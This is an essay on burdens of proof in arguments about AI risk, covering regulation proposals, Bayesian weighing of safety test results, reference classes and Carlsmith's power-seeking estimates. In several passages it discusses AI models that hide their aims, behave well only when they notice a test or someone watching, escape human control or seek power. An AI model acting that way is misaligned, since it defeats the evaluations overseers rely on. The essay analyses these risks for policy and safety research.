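In *Reframing the burden of proof*, an online forum post from April 2023, the policy researcher Akash Wasil objected to a view that was common among people who test AI models for dangerous abilities (Akash, 2023). Wasil complained that some of them would let a company release any model in which ARC Evals, an independent testing group, had found nothing wrong. Wasil argued that companies should instead have to provide evidence that their models are safe, and that a government body should review that evidence.

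Akash gave three reasons for presuming danger. First, the worst outcome is the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, while haste would bring safe AI a few years or decades sooner (a later section weighs the two). Second, testers may never have methods that reliably catch every danger, especially if a model hides its aims. Third, companies have more money, expertise and access to the models than outside auditors do. Akash conceded that progress might be gradual and failures easy to spot, but did not want to rely on that.

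The point about testing is the strongest argument for shifting the burden of proof. If tests were nearly perfect, they would settle most cases and the burden would rarely matter. The extreme stakes justify caution, but a government could also be cautious by leaving the burden on critics and requiring very little evidence from them.

Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that a test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. The ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after someone improves the model, and an advanced model may behave differently during evaluation. They conclude that developers of powerful future systems should have to show that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits", and that nobody should treat such systems as "safe unless proven unsafe".

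They add that people who disagree about the future of AI could all accept this rule, because it is easier to show that a less capable system is safe. If the sceptics are right and AI's abilities remain modest, developers will find the burden light. This makes the proposal attractive, but it depends on regulators asking less of weaker systems.

Yampolskiy asks for far more. He says developers, like the makers of any other product, must show that their AI will be safe whatever its abilities, however people modify it and however long they use it. No maker of kitchen knives could meet that standard. Yampolskiy calls it "a very high standard to meet" and compares it to showing that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone. He thinks the most anyone can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", so by his own account no developer could meet the standard.

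In October 2025, scientists, religious leaders and politicians from left and right signed a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that can outdo all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement, quoted in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

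The statement does not specify who must produce the evidence, but development stays banned until somebody does, so in practice the burden falls on whoever wants to build superintelligence. Scientific consensus is a demanding standard, because a determined minority of experts could prevent it for years. The condition about public support does not depend on evidence of safety. People might reject a safe superintelligence because they did not want to lose their work or their place in the world, and someone who supports this condition thinks the public has a right to refuse it.

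Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the text calls for a "prohibition". Whether "prohibition" is a fair description depends on whether anyone could meet the proposal's conditions.

### Is it a ban under another name?

A commenter on Akash's post *Reframing the burden of proof* raised the same question more bluntly: "If you think that AI development should be banned, you should say that." Akash answered that requiring developers to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe seemed quite different from banning development. The commenter replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, and that such a rule would make sense if people already knew that some kinds of model were safe and wanted developers to show they were using one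 of them.

The critic expected the rule to stop all AI development if officials applied it literally. If they applied it loosely, the critic thought, companies would meet it in ways that had little to do with whether a model was safe. They might write a six-thousand-page "proof" to satisfy a government office, which only large firms could afford, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

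It is hard to prove that a model will never cause serious harm, because that claim covers every future user and every future use. People sometimes put this objection as "nobody can prove a negative", but some negatives are easy to prove, such as that there is no elephant in a room. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A government that required this assurance for AI would have to stop people from using models directly and allow them only narrow, controlled services. The companies that ran those services would keep full access to the models, which would give them a great deal of power.

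The critics are right to object to a demand for literal proof. Another reader of the post suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead, and expected that in practice a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding any problems. This would not be a ban, but it would bring back the practice that Akash wanted to end, in which a model counts as safe because testers have found nothing wrong, so a company could meet its formal burden by searching badly.

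A useful rule has to require something between these two. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and that developers show they are below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Nuclear regulators already similarly require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

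This means a developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below a set limit, not that the model cannot cause one, so a model that carries some risk can still pass. It also lets people argue separately about how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence must be that the true risk is no higher. For the grid, a regulator might accept a 1% chance of a national blackout in the first year and ask for clear and convincing evidence that the chance is no higher than that. The company might then fail because its system is too risky or because nobody knows how risky it is, and these failures call for different remedies.

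The limits also need to specify a time period. The examples from Wasil and colleagues do not, so 1 in 100,000 per model could mean per year or over the model's whole life. If fifty models each carried that risk every year, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. Taleb worried about repeated small risks like these.

A stated limit can still be impossible to meet. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a company would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of human extinction. Developers would have to rely on understanding how the model works. Wasil and colleagues suggest a test in which developers receive 100 models, some of which obey instructions only when they detect that someone is watching. The developers would have to identify these by examining the models' internal workings, using only cases in which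 all the models behave alike. Wasil and colleagues thought in 2024 that such research had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

So the rule could still work as a ban on the most capable systems for as long as the science is inadequate. Developers could end the ban by producing evidence, and they could still release models too weak to do much damage. Supporters should admit that the rule could have this effect, since many of them want such a ban for systems that nobody understands. Critics can object that the limit is too strict or that foreign developers would ignore it, but they can no longer say that the rule is impossible to meet by definition.

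## What is wrong with using a burden of proof to decide what to believe?

A regulator who sets a limit on risk still has to work out how large the risk is, and critics say that a burden of proof cannot help with this. In a short online comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the burden of proof "a bad framing for epistemics" (working out what is true). He wrote that other people have no duty to supply the exact arguments that would convince you. In his view, your job is to find out whether the claim is true, and whether someone has argued well for it usually has little bearing on that.

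Shah did not set this out step by step, but the critique seems to rest on four premises:

1. Whether a technology is dangerous does not depend on how well anyone has argued about it.
2. How probable someone thinks the danger is should depend on all the evidence they have, whichever side it favours.
3. A burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and people place it where they do for reasons such as fairness, cost and convenience.
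4. One side's failure to make its case is not, by itself, evidence that its claim is false.

If all four are true, a burden of proof cannot tell anyone how probable the danger is.

Suppose a regulator holds a hearing about the grid system, and the critics' only expert misses her train. Under a presumption of safety, the company wins. But the expert's absence doesn't change the fact that the system overrode its operators on two nights. An engineer who had a credence of 0.2 in a serious failure before the hearing has learned nothing new about the system, so her credence should still be 0.2.

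The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, since a refusal to share evidence is sometimes evidence itself. If the company refused to release its records of those two nights, the engineer would have reason to worry, because the company has the records and would gain by publishing them if they were reassuring. But her reason would depend on what the company knows and wants, so it would be just as good if the critics bore the burden of proof. Shah allows for this kind of inference, though he thinks people usually make it when they shouldn't. The next section explains how to judge what missing evidence is worth.

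His remark that good arguments have little bearing on the truth is harder to accept. True claims are usually easier to argue for than false ones, so it is a bad sign for a claim if capable people have spent years failing to make a case for it. But the critique needs only the weaker point that a failure to argue matters to the extent that we can learn something about the evidence from it. We learn nothing about the evidence when someone fails to argue because they missed a train.

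### Verdicts and beliefs

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that ordinary discussions, unlike trials, need no verdict, because they can end with people more or less confident than before. If the engineer reads a new report and her credence rises from 0.2 to 0.3, nobody has to declare a winner, so no default is needed. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) quotes Hahn and Oaksford's condition for a burden to be worth talking about, that there must be "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted". The decision to switch on the grid system has such a threshold, but the engineer's estimate does not.

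Dare and Kingsbury (2008) reach a similar conclusion in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* by asking what a discussion is for. They think unequal burdens make sense mainly where people care more about something other than the truth, such as the speakers' skill in a formal debate. Under the guidelines of a debating association in Auckland, judges should let a weak argument stand until the other team rebuts it, and should not penalise an error of fact unless the other team points it out. These rules would be a poor way to find out whether the motion was true.

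Courts try to find out the truth, but they sometimes put protecting people's rights first. Dare and Kingsbury describe a New Zealand case in which police found marijuana in a man's pocket. The judge ruled that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge, but the dismissal is no reason to believe that the man wasn't carrying marijuana.

Dare and Kingsbury put safety in the same group. A handyman comes to clean a homeowner's gutters, finds his ladder too short, and borrows another. They think the homeowner should have to show that the borrowed ladder is safe, on the principle "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". So they support something like a presumption of danger as a rule for deciding whether to climb. They object only to treating such a rule as a way to find out what condition the ladder is in.

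Dare and Kingsbury use an example from medicine to show the damage that using a burden of proof to decide what to believe can do. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. In 1983 two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting evidence that a bacterium was responsible. A national meeting of gastroenterologists turned down only eight of 67 papers, and Marshall's was one of them. A controlled trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, but the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame doctors for treating the acid theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence could overturn.

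Dare and Kingsbury also report a partial excuse for the doctors. One defender of the profession points out that acid-reducing drugs already healed about 95% of ulcers within weeks and had few side effects, while the early antibiotic treatments had more. A careful doctor in 1985 could therefore have thought that a bacterium probably caused ulcers and still prescribed the older drugs. But the safety of those drugs was not evidence against a bacterial cause, and a doctor who cited it as evidence would have confused what to prescribe with what to believe.

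Many scientists would reply that new theories should face a heavier burden of proof than established ones, but Dare and Kingsbury think the burden only looks heavier. Both kinds of theory have to meet the same standard, but defenders of an established theory have less work to do because earlier scientists have already collected the evidence for it. If they are right, a sceptic who says that the burden is on people who predict an AI catastrophe, because theirs is the new claim, should be able to point to the evidence that earlier researchers collected for the old one. There is a lot of evidence for some old claims, such as that the earth is round, but people have believed others for a long time without checking them.

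### The mirror-image critic

A person who uses a burden of proof to decide what to believe must also choose which claim bears it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of new technologies, showed in a 2017 essay how arbitrary this choice can be. He compared two hypotheses about superintelligence. Under the first, superintelligence is so hard to build that humanity will not manage it by 2100, except by extreme luck. Under the second, it is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. Häggström assumes that exactly one is true and sees no obvious reason to favour either at the start.

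He was answering two colleagues who had criticised his views at a seminar in Gothenburg the year before. By his account, they agreed that superintelligence was physically possible, but they dismissed every argument that people might build it this century as showing a "mere logical possibility". One such argument was that engineers could scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware. His colleagues mentioned a possible complication and rejected the proposal. They did not ask what evidence supported their own view that nobody would succeed by 2100.

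Häggström then imagines a critic who prefers to put the burden of proof on those who doubt that superintelligence is possible. This critic says that if superintelligence is out of reach, something must be blocking the way, perhaps a mathematical result showing that the only way to find a working design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until someone demonstrates such an obstacle, the critic will assume that superintelligence is coming. Häggström does not endorse this reasoning, but he cannot see why it is any worse than his colleagues'. Two people who place the burden of proof on opposite sides can become certain of opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

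Häggström calls the habit "vulgopopperianism", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who emphasised that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, whereas no number of white swans can prove it. That asymmetry is real, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that all swans are white before looking at any. Waiting for a refutation is also a poor way to respond to a warning. The only observation that would refute the claim that superintelligence is out of reach, to the standard Häggström's colleagues seemed to want, is a working superintelligence, and by then it would be too late to prepare.

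A person can treat the two hypotheses alike without giving each a 50% chance. Someone could have weighed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that superintelligence by 2100 was quite unlikely. Häggström objects to reaching that conclusion by examining only the evidence for superintelligence by 2100 and finding it inconclusive.

### Does uncertainty mean that things will be fine?

The economist Tyler Cowen has often argued with people who fear AI. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) includes a description of an interview in which he says they "need to make a more convincing case" and are too ready to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. This sounds like an ordinary presumption of safety, but his fuller argument is more unusual because it starts from the claim that nobody can predict what AI will do.

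Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody foresaw how the printing press or fossil fuels would change the world. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also distrusts long chains of argument about the future, because it is easier to describe how things could collapse than how they might keep working, so people tend to become more pessimistic the longer they argue.

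The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduces this argument to the inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He says people had already made the same mistake about the timing of advanced AI, when they assumed that because nobody knew when it would arrive, it must be a long way off.

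Alexander tries three ways of improving Cowen's argument and tests them on an imagined case in which astronomers have just seen a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth. One version is that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so this one probably won't either. But no such starship has ever come before, and people can choose whichever comparison suits them. Alexander says that someone could equally compare AI to the dozen or so occasions on which a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, and conclude that extinction is nearly certain. That history is much less clear-cut than he suggests, but his point about choosing comparisons doesn't depend on it.

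Another version mistakenly infers that extinction must be improbable because it is only one of many possible futures. The number of futures someone can list has no fixed relation to how probable each one is. By this version's reasoning, people could make the alien starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts.

In Alexander's last version, the burden of proof is a rule that any scenario has a probability of zero until someone proves it. He compares this to the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors found no study of whether the virus could spread between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, because nobody had done the study. The doctors had assumed one answer by default and then reported it as a finding.

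He is right about all three, but his own rule for dealing with ignorance has a similar flaw. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50% each to the statements that it will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will change very little. No two of these can be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Complete ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies zero. Alexander put his own estimate of human extinction from AI at 33% and said he had reached it by thinking about the question a lot. That is a better basis than ignorance, and readers can ask him for his reasons.

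Alexander also leaves out part of Cowen's case. Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the unusually calm period in which most living Americans grew up is ending anyway. If the United States holds back, he argues, it will face upheaval without the benefits of AI, and China may build the technology first. He also does not want people to ignore the danger. He supports research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

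This is an argument about what to do, so the charge of fallacy does not apply to it. But it does need an estimate of the danger. The upheavals of waiting would look mild compared with a 50% chance of killing everyone, but not compared with a one-in-a-million chance. Cowen can't both refuse to estimate the risk and conclude that it is worth taking. Calling it a "distant possibility" is already a rough estimate, and Alexander can fairly ask whether he means 1% or 10%.

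Cowen's warning about pessimism deserves more credit than Alexander gives it. If long discussions of the future reliably push people towards disaster stories, someone who has spent years in such discussions should trust their own conclusion less. They should adjust their estimate according to how strong the bias is, but the bias cannot justify refusing to follow the arguments at all.

### What a debate rewards

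On 22 June 2023, before a paying audience in Toronto, four scientists debated the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The event was one of the Munk Debates, in which the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains support wins.

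Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against the motion and names LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed it, the winners, even though 64% of the audience still agreed with it.

Even the swing is hard to interpret. The voting system broke down at the end of the debate, and people had to email their second vote later. If only a few hundred did so, a difference of three points could easily be due to who replied. A week after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that does not follow from the figures, because the swing would also have been three points if 20% had moved one way and 17% the other.

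The motion set no standard of proof, so each side could choose one that suited it. Mitchell called the fears ungrounded speculation, which implies that those who raise an alarm need solid evidence for it. Tegmark argued that nobody could rule the danger out, which implies that those who deny the danger need solid evidence. In the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an online post about the result ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one reader accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof. Another suggested starting the next debate by telling the audience that the motion has only "a low bar" to cross, listing the replies they will hear from the other side, and explaining why each fails.

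This advice is sound for winning a debate, and it is a defensible reading of the motion, since something can pose a threat without being likely to happen. But a burden of proof, whether high or low, would not help a listener who wanted to know how dangerous AI is. She would want to hear the best points on both sides, including the ones each team would rather she forgot. A debater who volunteers a weakness in his own case helps her but becomes less likely to win.

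Organisers can ask people for probabilities instead of votes. *Views on AI Existential Risk* is one such survey, from an event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

 

Attendees answered the same questions before and after the event, including how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it unimpeded. The Harvard survey matched the before and after answers of 89 people, whose median estimate afterward was 70%. People who choose to spend an evening on that book are not typical, and their estimate is no better a guide to the danger than the vote in Toronto. But someone answering this question can move from 40% to 35% without switching sides.

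### Having evidence and giving arguments

The critics have the stronger case so far, but people do seem to owe each other arguments, even when they only want the truth. For example, we would expect a stranger to offer proof if he said that the Crimean War never happened, but not if he said that his name was Chris.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster explain this by distinguishing two kinds of burden. An attitudinal burden is a duty to have enough evidence before believing something. A dialectical burden is a duty to offer arguments to others in a discussion. Someone can have either without the other. For example, a person who believes the earth is round should have good grounds for that belief but need not give them whenever the subject comes up.

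Aijaz and colleagues argue that the attitudinal burden is the same on both sides when people only want to know what is true. Evidence that raises the probability of danger from 20% to 30% also lowers the probability of safety from 80% to 70%. These are the same change, so it would make no sense to demand stricter evidence for one than for the other.

The attitudinal burden becomes uneven only when someone has to act and one mistake would be worse than the other. Aijaz and colleagues contrast the borrowed ladder with a fork in the road. A driver who is late for an appointment loses as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right, so she should go whichever way the evidence points. If the man with the ladder wrongly trusts it, he could die, but if he wrongly distrusts it, some gutters will just stay dirty. He therefore needs strong evidence that it is safe before he climbs. They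 add that he can stay on the ground even if he thinks the ladder will probably hold him.

Dialectical burdens are uneven much more often, because people have limited time to search for the truth. They save time by letting obvious claims pass and asking for reasons for outlandish ones. They also save time by asking whoever already has the evidence. Tax authorities, for example, ask people to document their own income because taxpayers have the records and the authority would have to hunt for them. Dare and Kingsbury had already treated tax as an exception to their own rule, because putting the burden on the taxpayer helps the state find out the truth.

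For AI, these considerations put burdens on both sides. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone is making a claim that many people find outlandish, and should explain how it could happen. A company that says its new model is safe has test results that outsiders have not seen, and should share them. Each side should argue for its own claim, even if the other has not done so. Both slogans assume a single burden of proof for the whole dispute, which would excuse one side from giving an argument.

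The person making an outlandish claim may also have a lighter burden than sceptics suppose. Aijaz and colleagues think that naming a credible source, such as an expert or a government leak, can sometimes be enough. This would not establish the claim, but it would give the other side just as much reason to argue. By that standard, people who cite the published arguments of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton deserve a reply, even from someone who thinks both men are mistaken. Aijaz and colleagues add that if a rumour is spreading fast, it may be most efficient for someone to rebut it at once, even if the people who started it have done little or nothing to support it.

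None of this justifies concluding that a claim is improbable because nobody has met the burden of proving it. A dialectical burden helps a group decide who should speak next. If that person says nothing, the group has one argument fewer than it hoped for, and everyone should keep the credence that the evidence they do have supports.

People sometimes talk about belief as a yes-or-no matter, and then some threshold seems unavoidable. An engineer may reasonably refuse to say "I believe the grid system is safe" until her credence in its safety passes 95%, and may want a higher figure for a nuclear plant. A burden of proof could sensibly govern what she is willing to assert or sign. But her credence would still come from the evidence, and she should report it if someone needs it to make a decision.

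### Claims nobody has time to check

One of Häggström's opponents asked him whether people must work out the probability of every scenario, however crazy, before they can say that other things are more pressing. He had just compared an AI catastrophe to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would make a black hole and destroy the world, which physicists had answered with detailed calculations. It is a good question. Suppose an official receives 1,000 warnings a year and can investigate only 50. She has to choose, and it is sensible to begin with the ones with decent arguments.

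When someone raised a similar objection, Shah agreed that people can reasonably filter claims this way, but he wanted them to describe this accurately. They should say that they are not looking into a claim because nobody has argued for it well and their time is limited, not that they disbelieve it for that reason. If the official files her 950 uninvestigated warnings under "false", she will mislead anyone who later reads the file. The doctors in Alexander's story would have done much less harm if they had said that nobody had yet studied whether the virus spread between people.

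Shah's distinction is hard to apply in practice, because an official who has not looked into a warning often acts as she would if she disbelieved it. If she leaves the grid system on, the connected homes face the same risk either way. She also needs at least a rough guess about the warnings she ignores to tell whether she is ignoring the right ones. A poorly argued warning about a national blackout may deserve her attention before a well-argued one about a faulty meter.

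Limited attention is therefore a better excuse for some people than for others. A dentist who has never read about AI risk can say so and get on with her work. A legislator about to vote on AI, or a company building it, cannot leave the question to whoever argues best, because working out the answer is part of the job. If the worriers have argued their case badly, legislators and companies should try to improve it themselves and see whether it holds up, and do the same for the reassuring case.

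The critique therefore applies more narrowly than Shah's wording suggests. Burdens of proof are useful in discussions, where they save time and bring out evidence that one side holds. The mistake is using either slogan to set a probability. The grid's operators may fairly refuse to switch the system on until the company explains the two overrides, but someone still has to go through the records of those nights to find out how likely a blackout is.

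## How is evidence of danger weighed?

Anyone who goes through the grid's records will need a way to turn what they find into a probability. The standard way is Bayes's rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a 10% chance of danger means odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9.

The rule combines two numbers. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. A likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

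new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the evidence is twice as likely when a system is dangerous as when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of danger double. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence may seem.

At the grid hearing, the critics' expert was equally likely to miss her train whether the system was safe or dangerous, so her absence has a ratio of 1. A company's refusal to release its records can be evidence of danger. Suppose companies with dangerous systems refuse such requests 80% of the time, and companies with safe systems refuse 40% of the time because their lawyers dislike disclosure. The ratio is then 2, and an engineer who began with a 20% credence that the system was dangerous (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to about 33% (odds of 1 to 2).

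### Three passed tests

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, meaning it would escape human control if it got the chance. Three teams test the model, and it passes every time. A safe model has a 95% chance of passing each test, because the tests occasionally raise false alarms, while a dangerous model has a 50% chance.

Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If the tests are independent, the regulator can multiply by this ratio three times:

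1/9 × (0.5/0.95)³ ≈ 0.016

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's model is dangerous, and three teams test it independently. A safe model would pass each test with probability 0.95, and a dangerous one with probability 0.5. If the model passes all three tests, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 1.6%, roughly a sixth of what it was. But if a dangerous model would pass each test with probability 0.9, the same three passes lower the probability only to about 8.6%. In either case, the company could truthfully announce that three teams had found no evidence of danger. How much the announcement should reassure people depends on how likely the tests were to detect danger if it was there.

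The tests are independent only if a dangerous model that has passed one is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the next, and likewise for safe models. Suppose all three teams use the same method, so that a model that passes one team's test will pass all three. The three passes then count as one, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to about 5.5%. A fourth team using that method would not lower it further. A regulator would learn more from a different kind of test, even a slightly weaker one.

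With the original tests, a failure would be much stronger evidence than a pass. A dangerous model fails half the time and a safe one fails 5% of the time, so a failure is 10 times as likely if the model is dangerous. A single failure therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 53%. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that tests can reveal a dangerous ability more reliably than they can rule one out.

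A pass is still some evidence of safety. Before the first test, the regulator should see a 90.5% chance of a pass, which would lower her estimate of the chance of danger to 5.5%, and a 9.5% chance of a failure, which would raise it to 53%. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average to the 10% she started with. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a failure must therefore lower it after a pass, though perhaps only slightly.

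Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that AI models can now often tell safety tests from ordinary use, and that newer models do so better than older ones. If dangerous models behave well whenever they notice a test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety, and its ratio is closer to 1. The ratio could even rise above 1, because a dangerous model that always behaved well in tests might pass 99% of the time, more often than a safe model that makes honest mistakes. Three passes would then slightly raise the estimated probability of danger, to about 11%. But noticing a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference.

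Testers can estimate how often dangerous models pass a test by planting faults. Wasil and colleagues proposed an exercise that would produce such an estimate, in which developers try to pick out models that obey only when someone is watching. If the developers caught 20 of 40 such models, the test would miss about half of the faults of that kind. Real faults might be harder to find than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

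Some people object that without large trials such numbers are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgement. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who had no large trials to draw on either, had warned against the launch. How rough the probabilities can be depends on the case. If a dangerous model passes each test between 40% and 60% of the time, three independent passes leave a danger of between 0.8% and 2.7%, which is a useful answer. If the pass rate can only be narrowed to between 50% and 99%, the passes might have removed most of the danger or almost none of it.

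### When finding nothing counts

Logicians have traditionally treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, but under Bayes's rule its strength is a matter of degree. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) describes an experiment that the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn published in 2004 to test whether ordinary people judge it this way. People found the argument that a drug was toxic because someone had seen a toxic effect more convincing than the argument that it was safe because nobody had. They also gave more weight to 50 studies than to one.

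In an experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as cloning and the privatisation of public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53, and arguments from negative evidence averaged 4.27. The quality of the source mattered far more. Arguments from a good source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from a poor one, such as passers-by on television, averaged 3.21. Arguments also scored slightly higher when the listener was already fairly convinced.

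In a second experiment, the researchers tested a form of argument that looks worse, which concludes that something exists because there is no evidence against it. An example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Seventy-two students judged arguments of this form about library catalogues, train timetables, hospital notes and newspaper archives, and did not dismiss them all. The argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing scored 6.16. The argument that the book was not there because the catalogue did not say it was there scored only 4.0.

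Hahn and her colleagues explain such results by how complete people think a record is. Suppose someone organising a staff picnic says that Smith has not said he isn't coming. This is hardly any reason to expect him if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it settles the matter if everyone has. They add that accusing someone of "shifting the burden of proof" does not explain what is wrong with the ghost argument, because a critic has to know that the evidence is weak before making the accusation. They think the evidence is weak because our tests would be bad at detecting a ghost and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

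These experiments are good evidence that people consider the right factors, but they don't show whether people weigh those factors correctly. Nobody told the participants how often the tests would miss a danger or compared their ratings with a correct answer. Someone can recognize that 50 studies are better than one and still give far too much weight to 50 studies that share the same flaw.

The same question about completeness applies to the claim that no AI system has ever taken over the world. A chess program from 1997 could not have done so whatever its goals were, so its good record has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence of safety. The record of recent systems, which can work for hours without supervision, is stronger evidence because they have had more chances to misbehave. But it is weaker evidence about future systems that could do much more harm without being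 caught or stopped.

### Which cases to compare

This arithmetic doesn't show where the regulator's 10% came from. People usually get a prior from a comparison class, a group of similar cases in which they can count how often the outcome occurred. To set a prior for a bridge collapse, an engineer can start with how often bridges of the same type have collapsed, then adjust for what she knows about this one.

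For AI, one obvious comparison class is past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. After *n* cases without an outcome, a simple rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace still gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next case. After 100 technologies, that is about 1%. But counting only the ten most sweeping inventions, such as farming and electricity, gives about 8%, and counting 10,000 patented machines gives 0.01%. The rule also does not correct for the fact that nobody would survive an extinction to count it.

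Another reference class is encounters with more capable competitors. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Scott Alexander's comparison with early human species also belongs to this class. The less capable side has often done badly in such encounters, so someone who starts from this class might have a prior of 50% or more.

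A comparison is good when both cases share whatever produced the outcome. People have kept control of steam engines partly because the engines have no goals, so the reassuring record of past technologies is a poorer guide to AI systems the more those systems pursue goals of their own. Chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or decide which ones to keep, so the alarming record of competitors is a poorer guide the more control developers have over what they build.

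Since neither class fits well, it makes sense to give some weight to both. Someone who puts 80% of the weight on past technologies, with a 1% risk, and 20% on competitors, with a 50% risk, gets a prior of 10.8%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and careful people may keep disagreeing about them. Whatever weights they choose, they should not count the same evidence twice. If the harmless record of past technologies has already lowered the prior, it should not be used again as new evidence to lower the estimated risk further.

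Carlsmith considers a third comparison, with detailed visions of the future, which he suspects are usually wrong. He also worries that most of the people he discusses AI with chose to work on its dangers. He says he tried to allow for both problems but found it difficult.

The choice of prior matters less when the evidence is strong. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise a prior of 1% to 91% and a prior of 10% to 99%, so two people who began far apart would end up close together. With a ratio of 2, they would end up at 2% and 18%. Much of the public argument about AI relies on weak evidence, which is one reason it rarely changes anyone's mind.

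### Ways to fail and ways to survive

Instead of looking for comparable cases, people can break the question into steps and estimate each one. Carlsmith gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier statements are true:

- **65%** that people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that outdo the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how to gain power.
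- **80%** that they will have strong incentives to build them.
- **40%** that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
- **65%** that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
- **40%** that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
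- **95%** that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith published this figure in 2021 and said a year later that his estimate had risen above 10%. He also warned readers not to rely on it much, since using his lowest and highest figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Someone who is now certain of the first two statements and keeps his other figures would get about 10%.

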